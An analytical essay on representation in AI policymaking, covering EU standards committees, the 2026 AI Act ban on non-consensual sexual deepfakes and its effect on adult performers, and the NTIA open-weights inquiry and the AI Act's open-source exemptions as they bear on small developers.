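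The government can change what such a body works on without changing who belongs to it. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" in models. An organisation that had joined to work on fairness was still a member, but the agreement no longer mentioned that work. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness.

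A 2020 law created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the President and the White House office that coordinates federal AI policy. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs most such committees, requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and their meetings to be generally open. The Commerce Department named the first 27 members in April 2022. About half worked for companies, including Microsoft, Google, IBM, Salesforce and Anthropic, and most of the others came from universities and non-profits. The members included a representative of the AFL-CIO but none from a disability organisation.

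With 27 seats, the committee cannot avoid some omissions, and because it advises on national strategy, it needs detailed use cases less than people writing a test do. Its open meetings partly make up for its small membership, because a group that learns the committee has misunderstood its use of AI can write in. European standards committees meet in private, so the public can normally comment only near the end, when national standards bodies publish a draft.

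### The standards committee

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, studied the committee's 143 members, Euronews reported in January 2025. It found that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, and that almost a quarter of these worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM had four each. Civil society supplied 9% of the members, about 13 people.

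The committee's own figures seem to contradict this. In March 2025 its Inclusiveness task group surveyed members about their backgrounds. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two claims could both be true if consultants called themselves independents. Moving the campaigners' 24 consultants out of the business group leaves 54 company representatives among 143 members, so 62% come from elsewhere. Most of the disagreement may therefore be about whom the consultants work for. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to make them disclose their clients, which would largely answer that question. Some groups may also have been more likely than others to answer the questionnaire.

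Nobody outside the committee can check either count. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer, and the Commission holds no official statistics. When Corporate Europe Observatory complained that there were no public minutes or lists of participants, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was part of the standards organisations' code of conduct. Under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who said it, or whom that person works for, without the person's consent. This rule may encourage frank discussion, but it also makes it very hard to find out whose use of AI an expert had in mind.

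The Commission defends a large role for industry, arguing that turning law into specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It made the same argument for giving model providers separate workshops on the GPAI Code. In both cases, the argument is a better reason to give industry a say in how errors are measured than in which errors matter.

Participation is expensive as well as technical. Employers normally pay for their experts' time, and drafting takes years. EU law partly compensates by funding four organisations to represent interests that could not otherwise afford a place. The Commission's figures are annual averages for all their standards work, not only AI:

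| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group |

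A Commission evaluation found that EU money covers most of the cost of taking part for these organisations, though they still struggle with the long process and a shortage of people who understand standards. The arrangement gives them real influence. For example, Small Business Standards leads the group that writes the risk-management standard, which probably matters most for deciding which harms a company has to consider.

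The four categories fit the three communities unevenly. Disabled people are consumers and workers, so two of the funded organisations have reason to speak for them. So does Equinet, a network of public equality bodies that takes part but is not one of the four. A company that publishes open-source tools can look to Small Business Standards, but a volunteer who does the same thing at weekends cannot, because the volunteer is not a business. In principle, Small Business Standards also represents small firms that make adult content, but it speaks for every small firm in Europe and has little reason to spend its limited time on that one trade.

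The Ombudsman opened her inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether the same applies to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it doesn't, because drafts have no legal effect and disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests.

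The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, and noted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them and is working to give civil society a larger part in writing them. But she urged it to press the standards organisations for more openness and made several suggestions, which it need not follow. An outsider who reads a draft standard still cannot learn who wrote it.

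The Commission's review of draft standards may reduce the harm a lopsided committee could do. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, and about a dozen staff examined all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission has also rejected an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it defines risk in a fundamentally different way. So officials can catch a standard that defines risk wrongly, whoever wrote it. But they check whether a standard matches the law, is clear and can be tested. A requirement could pass on every point and still be unworkable without a compliance team, which a two-person developer doesn't have.

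## Adult content

People who make or use lawful adult content include performers, sex workers, erotic writers and film-makers, sex educators, firms that build sexual technology, and their adult customers. Many of their uses of AI are ordinary business. Some creators have chatbots handle conversations with fans, according to nss magazine. The performer Riley Reid co-founded Clona.ai, a site where people offer AI versions of themselves. 404 Media reported that other companion sites already had bots using performers' names, often with the performers having no control over what the bots said. Clona's engineers built their service on Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, so a restriction on open models could affect performers who don't know what an open model is.

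Other uses are easier to imagine than to document. A novelist may want help with a sex scene, and a sex educator may want diagrams that an image generator refuses to draw. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) examines the methods and motives of people who make sexual content with AI. Research like this could give someone reading consultation responses an independent list of uses to look for.

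The community does not include people who make sexual images of children, or of adults who have not agreed to them. But the same software can often make both the community's content and these images, and some firms ignore the difference. The Daily Beast's *How Porn Stars Are Fighting Back Against AI* describes an email in which a company called MagicPhoto asked the performer Alison Rey to become its ambassador. Her representative asked whether this meant promoting a service that undressed "any girl" without her consent, and the company's spokesperson said yes.

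Workers and businesses in the sector also disagree with each other. Salon's *Sex workers are fighting to own their likenesses in an AI world* (2026) reports that managers at Sheri's Ranch, a Nevada brothel, presented workers with a contract giving the managers perpetual control over the workers' intellectual property. The workers began organising a union. By contrast, 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers* describes a new contract clause at the porn site Lustery that rules out replacing performers with AI unless they consent. A trade association could represent both businesses, but it would struggle to represent the staff of both.

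### Attempts to be heard

The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance (ESWA) has been writing to European institutions about technology since at least 2021. Its *Gender Equality Strategy 2026-2030* (2025), a contribution to EU equality policy, describes ESWA as a network of more than 111 groups in 30 countries. Sex workers lead over half of the groups and make up the board and most of the staff. ESWA therefore represents sex workers much more directly than a digital-rights group would, though many of them have never made adult content. Its programme officer, Yigit Aydin, has pointed out that street cameras may worry a street-based sex worker more than online censorship does.

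Aydin gave that example in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Yigit Aydin, ESWA*. He also said that ESWA was following the AI Act and had contributed to a consultation by the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, part of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Fund, which has paid for ESWA's digital work since 2020, makes a stronger claim in *European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance*, crediting ESWA with having "successfully advocated" for sex workers' digital rights in the AI Act in 2021. The Fund names no passage that changed, and in 2021 the Act was only a proposal, so this is good evidence that ESWA took part in the debate but poor evidence that it influenced the Act.

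ESWA's early work was mostly about AI that other people use on sex workers. Aydin spoke of police software that predicts where they work, tools that claim to detect trafficking, and moderation systems that close accounts over the word "sex". ESWA's *Invisible Chains*, an account of a workshop it ran in February 2025, presents three cases:

- Roxy, a Black sex worker in Spain whose educational posts moderation software keeps removing
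- Angel, a single mother in the UK who found deepfake pornography made from her pictures
- Shirley, a Thai trans woman in the Netherlands whom age-checking systems mistake for a minor

All three are serious, and none is about a sex worker using AI for her own purposes. An official who had read everything ESWA sent could have concluded that the community only needed protecting from AI. The organisation presumably chose the most urgent problems, as any small group would, but this means that even a community speaking for itself can leave its own lawful uses of AI out of the record.

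Groups closer to the technology have pressed EU regulators to include the adult sector in discussions about AI. In September 2024 the group Open Mind AI published an open letter complaining that regulators were leaving the sector out. On 2 February 2026 the Digital Intimacy Coalition wrote to the Commission asking it to convene a meeting with the sector about AI regulation. MLex's *EU Commission pressed to discuss AI regulation with adult content group* (2026) describes the coalition as a network of experts, civil society groups, businesses and survivors. The coalition argued that the growth of adult deepfakes made a meeting more urgent. The Commission does not appear to have answered publicly, though it may have answered privately.

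The Digital Intimacy Coalition is hard to dismiss as a front for pornography companies. Alessandro Polidoro's talk *Pornography feels better without tech-giants!* presented it as a coalition of digital-rights organisations, survivors of gender-based violence, sex workers and sex-tech builders that campaigns for better regulation of online pornography. MLex's *Porn platforms' risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026) reports that the coalition studied Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos and judged that none fully met any of its nine criteria for assessing risk, and that they had failed to address AI-generated content.

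The EU's institutions have not shut the sector out completely. ESWA's *Digital Rights* page reports that in 2026 it stayed "in close contact" with policymakers at the Commission and in Parliament, "consulting on topics like the AI Act Omnibus". It also signed an April 2026 joint letter to the EU institutions defending the AI Act, published by EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups. Yet in a statement on pornography policy the same month, ESWA complained that officials were again making decisions without sex workers' voices "at the table". Both accounts can be true, because a group can be in contact with officials and still have no part in the meetings where they settle the text. ESWA also has a reason to stress its access when it describes its achievements and its exclusion when it lobbies.

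The American record is less clear. The obvious organisations to look for in the dockets are the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which defends sexual freedom. Imbue and Aaronson counted NTIA's commenters by type, so their totals cannot show whether either organisation commented. The Free Speech Coalition would have been counted among the industry groups and Woodhull among the non-profits.

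### How the nudification ban came about

Apps that turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude, often called "nudifiers", had been spreading for years before EU lawmakers banned them. Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) describes a typical service, which asks for an email address and provides the first few pictures for free. The Grok scandal, which moved politicians to act, involved a much larger company. In early 2026, the chatbot's users generated huge numbers of sexual images of real people, including children. The European Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority opened investigations into AI-generated sexual images like these, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

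The Commission was not eager for a new ban and left one out of the Omnibus it proposed in November 2025. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports a written answer to four members of Parliament from Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. She thought existing law, starting with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, was already enough to secure a degree of compliance. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament added an equivalent at about the same time.

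A paper by the Council of the EU (2026) shows that member states agreed the Council's mandate on 13 March and two parliamentary committees voted on 18 March. The full Parliament confirmed its position on 25 March, the first trilogue took place the next day, and the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. A group that first learned of the ban from the mandate therefore had 55 days to influence it, less than the 12 weeks it would normally have had to fill in a questionnaire.

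On 23 February, more than 80 children's, family and mental health organisations and experts wrote to the two committees handling the Commission's proposal, complaining that it failed to protect children from nudifying systems (Eurochild, *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The family network COFACE Families Europe (2026) promoted a separate open letter that month, titled "No to Nudify". The ban that followed matched what these groups wanted, though the Grok scandal and the members of Parliament who had taken it up would probably have led to something similar without them.

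The adult sector had a limited chance to comment in the summer of 2025, when the Commission asked whether the AI Act's list of prohibited practices needed changing. But that was months before the Grok scandal and before anyone had drafted this ban. A performer would have had to foresee the ban to explain which of her uses it should allow.

In June 2026, EDRi and eight other organisations set out their objections in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They called the harm from non-consensual images severe, but objected to both the wording and the legislative route. Article 112 of the AI Act already lets the Commission propose changes to the prohibitions every year, and EDRi argues that using it would have allowed a proper assessment and adequate consultation, "particularly with impacted communities". ESWA was not among the nine organisations, but they wrote that a broad ban might harm sex workers,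 consensual adult expression and sexual health information, which is a good example of representation by proxy. Their paper came about a month after the deal, when members of Parliament could realistically only accept or reject the whole package. They accepted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

### What the ban covers

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the operative text, which prohibits supplying or using AI to make or alter lifelike pictures, video, sound "or similar material" that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in a sexually explicit act. The prohibition does not apply if the person's consent to that particular generation or manipulation is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation defines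 intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

A provider can break the rule through weak safeguards alone, but a deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Private users are not deployers under the Act, so the ban affects them mainly through the companies whose software they use, though criminal law may also apply to them.

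| Use of AI | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A performer generates explicit scenes of herself for sale | Lawful, because she consents |
| A firm sells explicit scenes of performers who have licensed their likeness | Lawful with each performer's explicit consent, which the firm needs a way to prove |
| A film-maker brightens an explicit scene or changes its background | Lawful; this does not count as manipulation |
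| A film-maker makes an actor more exposed than in the original footage | Unlawful without that actor's explicit consent |
| An artist generates a nude of nobody in particular | Outside the ban |
| A novelist drafts a sex scene with a chatbot | Almost certainly outside, since the ban concerns images, video, audio and similar material |
| An app lets users undress photographs of strangers | Unlawful for the provider |

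On paper, the ban restricts the lawful sector very little, and the recitals describe it as "closely tailored". The consent exception also fits what ESWA wanted. In its April statement, ESWA asked lawmakers to focus on consent rather than on whether material is synthetic. But Parliament had adopted a ban on non-consensual material the month before, and any such ban has to allow images made with consent. ESWA may have pressed the point earlier in private, though without a record of that, its influence on the exception is unproven.

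Recital 12 gives examples of permitted applications, including virtual clothes fitting, anatomical simulations and mammograms. It also protects non-realistic artistic nudes. It does not mention performers who sell their own likeness for consensual explicit imagery. The general wording on consent covers them, so they lose no legal protection. The omission may still hurt them in practice, because a company lawyer deciding whether to allow a feature will see that the recital lists mammograms as permitted but doesn't mention pornography.

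### Licensing a likeness

A performer who licenses her face, body and voice to a small firm that generates videos for fans would depend on the consent exception every day. The firm's system is designed to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person, so it is unlawful unless her consent meets all five conditions in the text.

The requirements that consent be "specific" and "freely given" are the difficult ones. A contract that let the firm make anything it liked forever would be hard to call specific consent to "that generation". If an employer made signing a condition of keeping a performer's job, as workers might fear with a contract like the one in Nevada, she could argue that her consent was not freely given. In these cases the ban could strengthen performers against the businesses that use them. It is less clear whether a performer must approve every video or could approve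 a type of scene in advance. Approving each video would protect her best, but it might make an automated service for thousands of fans impossible to run. If a scene includes another performer, the firm needs that person's consent too.

The firm also has to show that the consent is real. Under Recital 12, a provider of such a system should distribute it in a way that allows "reliable collection and demonstration of consent", in line with data protection law. The simplest method would be to keep a copy of the performer's identity document with her explicit images. If she works under a stage name, a leak of that file could harm her more than losing the licence fee.

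ESWA raised a similar problem in 2021. Members of Parliament working on the DSA were considering a rule to stop revenge porn by requiring people who upload pornography to register a phone number. In a letter that November, ESWA (2021) warned that sex workers who feared exposure would turn to intermediaries for a number and become more dependent on them. It also predicted that the rule would not stop non-consensual publishing, since anyone can buy a SIM card for a single purpose. Aydin complained that nobody had consulted sex workers. An official who remembered that dispute would have had good reason to ask in 2026 how a performer could prove consent without revealing her legal name.

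The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. That could still put it out of business, and companies are not fined for blocking too much, so a cautious firm will refuse doubtful requests. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for a nude or sexual image of a person. These filters came before the ban, and several lists of AI risks also include sexual content, so performers whose requests are refused usually cannot tell whether the law is the reason.

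EDRi's fear of over-filtering is therefore plausible but still a prediction, because the ban has applied only since 2 December. A tool that accepted a performer's proof of consent in November and refused it in January would be evidence of over-filtering. A company that never allowed explicit images cannot supply that evidence.

### Why the sector is hard to hear

Stigma makes it dangerous for sex workers to sign a comment. Angel, in ESWA's workshop, also worked as a hotel receptionist, and the deepfakes put that job and custody of her children at risk. A signed letter to an agency about her work could have put them at risk too. The leader of the union drive at Sheri's Ranch uses a stage name for safety. The European AI & Society Fund found that many sex workers do not trust the DSA's complaint procedures to keep their identity private. ESWA's 2025 submission describes a wider mistrust of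 the authorities and includes a survivor's account of being told by police that rape was simply part of the work.

This explains why individuals stay silent better than it explains why the sector does. An organisation can sign a letter so that its members don't have to, as ESWA has been doing for five years. Its record suggests that a stigmatised group can participate regularly if somebody pays for staff. The Fund's money arrived in 2020, the same year ESWA's digital rights programme began. But that is only one case, and the Fund may have chosen ESWA because it was already well organised.

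Banks and platforms make it harder for sex workers to organise. The Daily Beast reports that major banks have closed performers' accounts. Aydin lists Mastercard, PayPal and Airbnb among the companies whose policies shut sex workers out, and traces many such policies to FOSTA/SESTA, a 2018 American anti-trafficking law that made platforms liable for what their users do. In 2021 OnlyFans decided to ban pornography under pressure from payment companies, but reversed the decision after protests. Aydin adds that sex-worker organisations regularly lose social media accounts because their names or posts contain the word "sex". It seems reasonable to infer that a group that has to rebuild its mailing list has less time for the AI Office's questionnaires.

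Some officials also seem to find the sector embarrassing. MLex's *European Commission to hold roundtable with porn stakeholders* reports that the Commission withdrew from an adult-industry conference and then planned its own meeting with the sector about the DSA. Officials were apparently willing to talk once they controlled the setting. They also had a practical reason to talk, since the Commission supervises the largest pornography sites under the DSA and cannot easily do so without speaking to them. The AI Act does not create the same need, because a small studio that licenses likenesses is too minor to be worth a meeting.

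Customers have even less representation. ESWA represents sex workers, and Free Speech Coalition Europe's *10 Steps to a Safer Digital Space*, a petition to members of the European Parliament, describes its organiser as a trade association for workers and businesses. Adults who pay for consensual AI companions have no equivalent body, and few would want to be named as members of one.

### The claims of victims and children

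Many people would reply that lawmakers were right to listen to victims first. Michael McNamara, who led the work for one of Parliament's two committees, said nudification apps hurt "real people, overwhelmingly women". The damage from a fake sexual image can last for years, while a performer who loses an AI tool can go back to a camera. Children cannot answer consultations themselves and need adults to speak for them. The problem was also growing quickly, so another three months of consultation could have meant many more victims. Terre des Hommes' *More than 100 child rights organisations urge EU leaders to be ambitious* reports that searches found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, against 13 in 2024. Some of the rise may come from better searching, but that could hardly explain all of a 260-fold increase.

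This is a strong argument for banning the apps quickly, but a weaker one for not consulting the adult sector, partly because no lawful business needs images of abused children. ESWA says it wants to help eradicate both child abuse material and non-consensual images. The more serious disagreements are about the details of the consent rules, and the sector's members are often victims of consent violations themselves.

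Face-swapping shows what drafters could have learned from sex workers. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in 2017, posted videos with film stars' faces on porn performers' bodies. The lawyer Corey Silverstein told MIT Technology Review that this use of performers' bodies without consent "happens all the time". The new ban requires consent only from identifiable people. That includes the film star whose face appears, but usually not the performer whose body is used, unless a tattoo or scar identifies her. If the person whose face is shown agrees to the video, or if software invented the face, the ban doesn't protect the performer. She would have to rely on copyright, data protection or some other law, and ESWA says sex workers often struggle to be recognized as "valid victims".

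Performers and other victims want partly different things from checks on consent. Thorough identity checks protect a woman whose former partner uploads her photographs with a forged consent form, but a performer hiding her work from her family is safer if the firm keeps as few documents as possible. An independent checker might satisfy both by confirming the depicted person's consent without passing on her name. Officials would need to hear from women in both situations to know whether this would work.

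Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, which leaves a little over five weeks, including the Christmas holidays, for people to explain how performers license their likenesses.

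## Small open-source developers

Some small open-source developers are volunteers who publish AI models or tools in the evenings, and others work in start-ups or university research groups. Few train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune someone else's published model, training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the original handles badly. They also merge several models into one and "quantise" models, storing the weights (the trained parameters) less precisely so that a model fits on a home computer. NTIA noted in its July 2024 report on open-weight models that this work usually takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new model.

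Google, Microsoft and Meta also publish model weights. According to NTIA's notes, Meta aimed to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $7 billion at a modest price per chip. A hobbyist may have one graphics card. Meta gives hobbyists models to work on, and they find new uses for them, but Meta can stop publishing whenever it likes. A letter from Meta is therefore good evidence of what small developers need only where their interests coincide.

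Before it received any comments, NTIA had already suggested in its February 2024 request for comment that open models could help "less resourced actors", such as small businesses, academic institutions and underfunded entrepreneurs. When its final report discussed adapting a model to another language, it cited a research paper on a Taiwanese model rather than a public comment.

### What the submissions asked for

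Most individuals who wrote to the 2024 docket supported open systems, but Aaronson recorded few of their reasons. The organisations' requests are easier to trace. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, summarised letters from 31 organisations. It chose letters it found "compelling", so opponents of open models are probably under-represented. The table combines these summaries with passages that NTIA quoted.

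| Commenter | Connection to small developers | What it argued or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative | Defends open-source software, which many of them write | Open models benefit society widely; its own process would produce a shared definition of open-source AI |
| Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and others, in a joint letter | Advocacy groups and the maker of the Firefox browser | Judge open models by marginal risk; they make research cheaper and help start-ups from more diverse communities |
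| Engine | Speaks for start-ups | Be careful about adding policy barriers to open resources; fit regulation to how people use AI |
| EleutherAI | Research group that began as a volunteer collective | Do not restrict open weights, because restrictions cost a lot and achieve little |
| Hugging Face | Hosts their models | Set standards for good practice, and require safety by design in both development and deployment |
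| Meta | Publishes models that they adapt | Set common standards for risk assessments and tests; open models made in the US serve the national interest |

EleutherAI explained most clearly why someone might need to run a model themselves. People who work with medical records, government benefits or personal finances may have to keep the data on their own machines, which a model they control lets them do. The Center for Democracy & Technology commented that some models, such as Mistral 7B, were now small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone. These descriptions are more useful to a drafter than general praise of innovation, though they describe kinds of work rather than any particular person's project.

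GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, argued that publishing weights does not make them "widely available" in practice, because "the default state is obscurity" and a model spreads only if platforms and users pass it on. NTIA quoted this in a note. The argument helps hobbyists in particular, since it implies that a fine-tuned model with forty downloads deserves much less official attention than a new release from Meta, even if the law calls both open.

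### Where Meta and small developers part

Nearly all these commenters opposed broad restrictions, and many, including Meta, wanted officials to consider marginal risk. They disagreed about what "open" should mean and who should pay for safety.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 required very large companies to ask for separate permission. That hardly matters to a hobbyist, but it means Meta alone decides the terms on which thousands of other people work. Engine warned NTIA that licence restrictions can make open resources less useful to start-ups. Lack of access to training data is a more practical problem. Hugging Face told NTIA that publishing the data along with the weights helps people find flaws and biases. Aaronson points out that Meta published code, weights and guides for its first two Llama models but no full description of the data. For example, a volunteer trying to find out why a model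 writes poor Welsh would want to check how much Welsh was in its training data.

EleutherAI said that funding was the main thing holding open models back, and that it could disappear "at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". Meta did not have this problem. It requested common testing standards, which are much easier to meet for a company with a safety team. If a standard required every published model to pass the same set of evaluations, running them might cost a hobbyist more than the fine-tuning did. Hugging Face also wanted standards, so Meta's request was not simply a way to burden small developers, but the details would greatly affect people who had no part in writing them.

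Mozilla's comment was blunter than most. It warned that big companies could co-opt openness, and that they had a long record of profiting from open-source technology without reinvesting in the communities that built it. Meta, a big company itself, could hardly have made this complaint on the community's behalf.

### The case for limits

Several commenters wanted conditions on the release of weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, thought that the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. But it wanted NTIA to set a precedent for stronger models, under which developers would release weights only if they were confident that no catastrophe would follow. OpenAI, which supported having both open and closed models, gave an example of what a company loses by publishing weights. It had caught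 state-backed hackers using its models and cut them off, which it said would have been impossible if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

Other warnings concerned people modifying open models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The center warned that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of a model cannot assume that others won't add it. NTIA also cited research in which fine-tuning removed the safety features from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Thorn, a child-protection group, wrote that offenders were already using open models to make images of child sexual abuse.

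These serious arguments are awkward for hobbyists, because a hobbyist uses the same technique, on much the same budget, as someone removing a model's safeguards. MIRI's condition would instead bind the companies that train the strongest models. A volunteer could keep adapting last year's model, but might get no new ones to adapt.

Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* argued that open models are safer than closed ones because millions of people can help check them. This is convincing for accidental flaws, but much less so for someone who wants the model to be dangerous. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* defended openness by pointing to the success of open-source software. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, accepted that open weights bring some of the same benefits as open-source software but drew important distinctions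 between them. An obvious one is that a programmer can read source code line by line and see what it does, whereas nobody can do this with a model's billions of weights.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It added that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect.

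Under the proposed monitoring, officials would collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. NTIA wanted them to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a restriction works best before the open model appears.

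An appendix illustrates the method with the example of a weapon. Suppose tests show that someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to build the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier can sell without legal restriction. The government should then consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If controlling the materials works, officials can address the danger without restricting open models.

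Small developers got most of what the organisations in the table had asked for. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test, recommended no immediate restriction, and suggested subsidies and shared computing resources for open research, which would help with the problem EleutherAI described. But the outcome also suited Meta, Google, IBM and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had all written in favour of open models or against acting on unproven fears, so it is not evidence that small developers had any influence of their own.

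Small developers also had reasons to worry about monitoring, which NTIA conceded could be costly, especially for smaller companies. NTIA suggested that if officials later restricted a class of models, those officials might require hosting platforms to remove the weights. Hobbyists depend on those platforms to find models and share their own.

NTIA focused mostly on "dual-use foundation models", which the President's order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA acknowledged that people were using far smaller models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. The largest version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had about three billion parameters. A size limit would therefore have exempted most hobbyists' models, including some causing harm that commenters could already document. The EU's later ban on nudifying systems has no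 size limit, so it can apply to small open image models.

US policy has since moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked the order behind the inquiry in January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release weights. Under the plan, NTIA was to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. One reason the plan gave for supporting open models was that they could become global standards and so had geostrategic value, which is close to Meta's argument about the national interest. Volunteers benefit too, but mainly because their interests happen to match a strategic aim.

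### The AI Act's open-source exemptions

The EU instead imposed duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models but exempted open-source providers from some of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, explain how it interprets these terms.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land, a marketing-technology news site, equates this with training a model of about one billion parameters on a large dataset. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm.

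| Duty | Ordinary provider | Open-source provider | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
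| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's (2025) strict reading, a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial or research use, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Llama 2's did. The provider may sell optional support but may not charge for the model or make people view adverts on the only site that hosts it.

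The ban on non-commercial licences could easily exclude volunteers from the exemption. Someone who releases a model "for non-commercial use only", hoping to stop companies from exploiting her work, loses the exemption, while a company that allows all uses keeps it. A safety clause is less likely to forfeit the exemption, since the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

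Volunteers may have another way to avoid the Act's duties. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, so a hobbyist with no business could argue that the duties do not apply to her. But the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and it judges each case separately. If several people develop a model for a collaborative that then publishes it, the provider will usually be whoever coordinates the project. A volunteer coordinator may not expect to become responsible for the project's copyright policy.

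### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most small developers modify other people's models, so the more important question for them is when a modification makes them a provider. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

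Take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a general-purpose model, but it is far below the threshold for systemic risk. The threshold for a modifier is a third of the total compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Now suppose that a volunteer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of Welsh and goes through them three times:

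6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

She has used about one fifty-thousandth of the original compute. Her work would take about ten hours on a good data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, while reaching the threshold would take 19 years. This kind of fine-tuning uses the same compute per token as the original training, so to reach the threshold she would need to train on five trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

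She may not know how much compute the original took, since companies often keep this secret. If she cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In this example, the substitute threshold is about a seventh of the real one, but still more than 2,000 times the compute she used. If she exceeded the threshold with an ordinary model, her duties would cover only her changes and the data she had added. With a systemic-risk model, she would take on the full set of safety duties, which no volunteer could realistically meet.

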